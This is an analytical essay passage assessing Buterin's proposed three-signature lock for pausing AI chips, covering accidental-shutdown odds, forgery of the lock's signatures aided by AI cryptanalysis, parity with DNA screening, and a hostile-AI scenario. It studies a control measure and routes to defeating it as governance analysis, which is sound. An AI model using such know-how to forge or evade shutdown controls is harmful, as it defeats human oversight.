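Requiring three signatures strongly protects against a corrupt decision to keep the chips running, because one honest body can stop them, but it doesn't protect against a corrupt or mistaken decision to stop them. One body could threaten to withhold its signature until governments met its demands, and hackers would have three targets.

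Suppose each of the three bodies had a 1 per cent chance of failing to sign in any given week because of an error, a cyberattack or a dispute. The chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year would be 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁶, or about 79 per cent. If two signatures out of three were enough, the chance would fall to about 1.5 per cent, but then two bodies could overrule a third that had seen a real danger. Buterin writes that merely having the switch would do developers little harm, but this is true only if accidental shutdowns are extremely rare.

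The lock also depends on cryptography that AI is getting better at breaking. An AI model helped weaken HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, before anybody had adopted it. Somebody who could forge the lock's signatures could keep the chips running, and changing the signature method in millions of finished chips might be difficult. Designers could use a better-tested scheme and make it replaceable, but the replacement process would need protection too.

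### Whether the chip switch is an AI exception

Buterin warns that a central authority can itself be the source of danger, yet he would give three international bodies the power to stop most of the world's AI. He proposes nothing like this for biology. A critic could say that he still treats AI as an exception when choosing controls, even if not when describing the danger.

His best defence is that AI chips are unusually easy to control. A few companies make the most advanced ones, and the largest data centres are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use. Inspectors could check these buildings without entering anybody's home. They might have to watch thousands of ordinary laboratories to get the same control over dangerous biology, and they would have to watch every kitchen if people could easily make nuclear weapons at home.

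This defence rests on a rule for technology in general. If a technology could devastate civilization and depends on something scarce and visible, governments may control that thing, provided the control affects few people and gentler measures would come too late. Governments already apply a similar rule to enriched uranium. Buterin accepts that nuclear non-proliferation has succeeded so far, though he doesn't expect any strategy of slowing technology to work forever.

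Anyone who accepts the rule for chips must also apply it to DNA synthesis. Specialized companies and machines supply most made-to-order DNA, and screening affects few people outside biology. A supporter of the soft pause should therefore have no objection in principle to compulsory screening, including in machines that laboratories own. Supporting an international lock on AI chips while leaving DNA screening voluntary would make an exception for AI, unless the supporter could explain why better vaccines and cleaner air would arrive in time.

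The two controls can take different forms. A DNA company can refuse one order and fill the next, because the danger lies in particular sequences. Stopping all DNA synthesis during a pandemic would also hold up the scientists making a vaccine. With AI, it is hard to tell from the chip alone whether it is helping to train a useful model or an uncontrollable one, since both may need the same general ability. It therefore makes some sense to screen DNA selectively and to stop AI chips all at once.

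The soft pause has a similar problem, however. In his reply to *AI 2027*, Buterin relies on other capable AI systems to help people build defences against a hostile one, and a switch that stopped nearly all industrial chips would stop those systems too. This matters less if the signers act before a hostile AI exists, since people could use the pause to study the problem and secure their infrastructure. During an attack, the pause would help only if the attacker depended on the chips more than the defenders did.

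The rule would also require Buterin to give up the switch once it stopped being narrow. He estimates that in about five years people could run on laptops the systems that now need a supercomputer. Controlling those systems would then require locks in everybody's computers, which he rejects as dystopian. If he accepted such locks for AI but still refused equally intrusive controls on biology, he would again be making an exception for AI. To keep to the rule, he would have to rely on whatever defences people had built by then.
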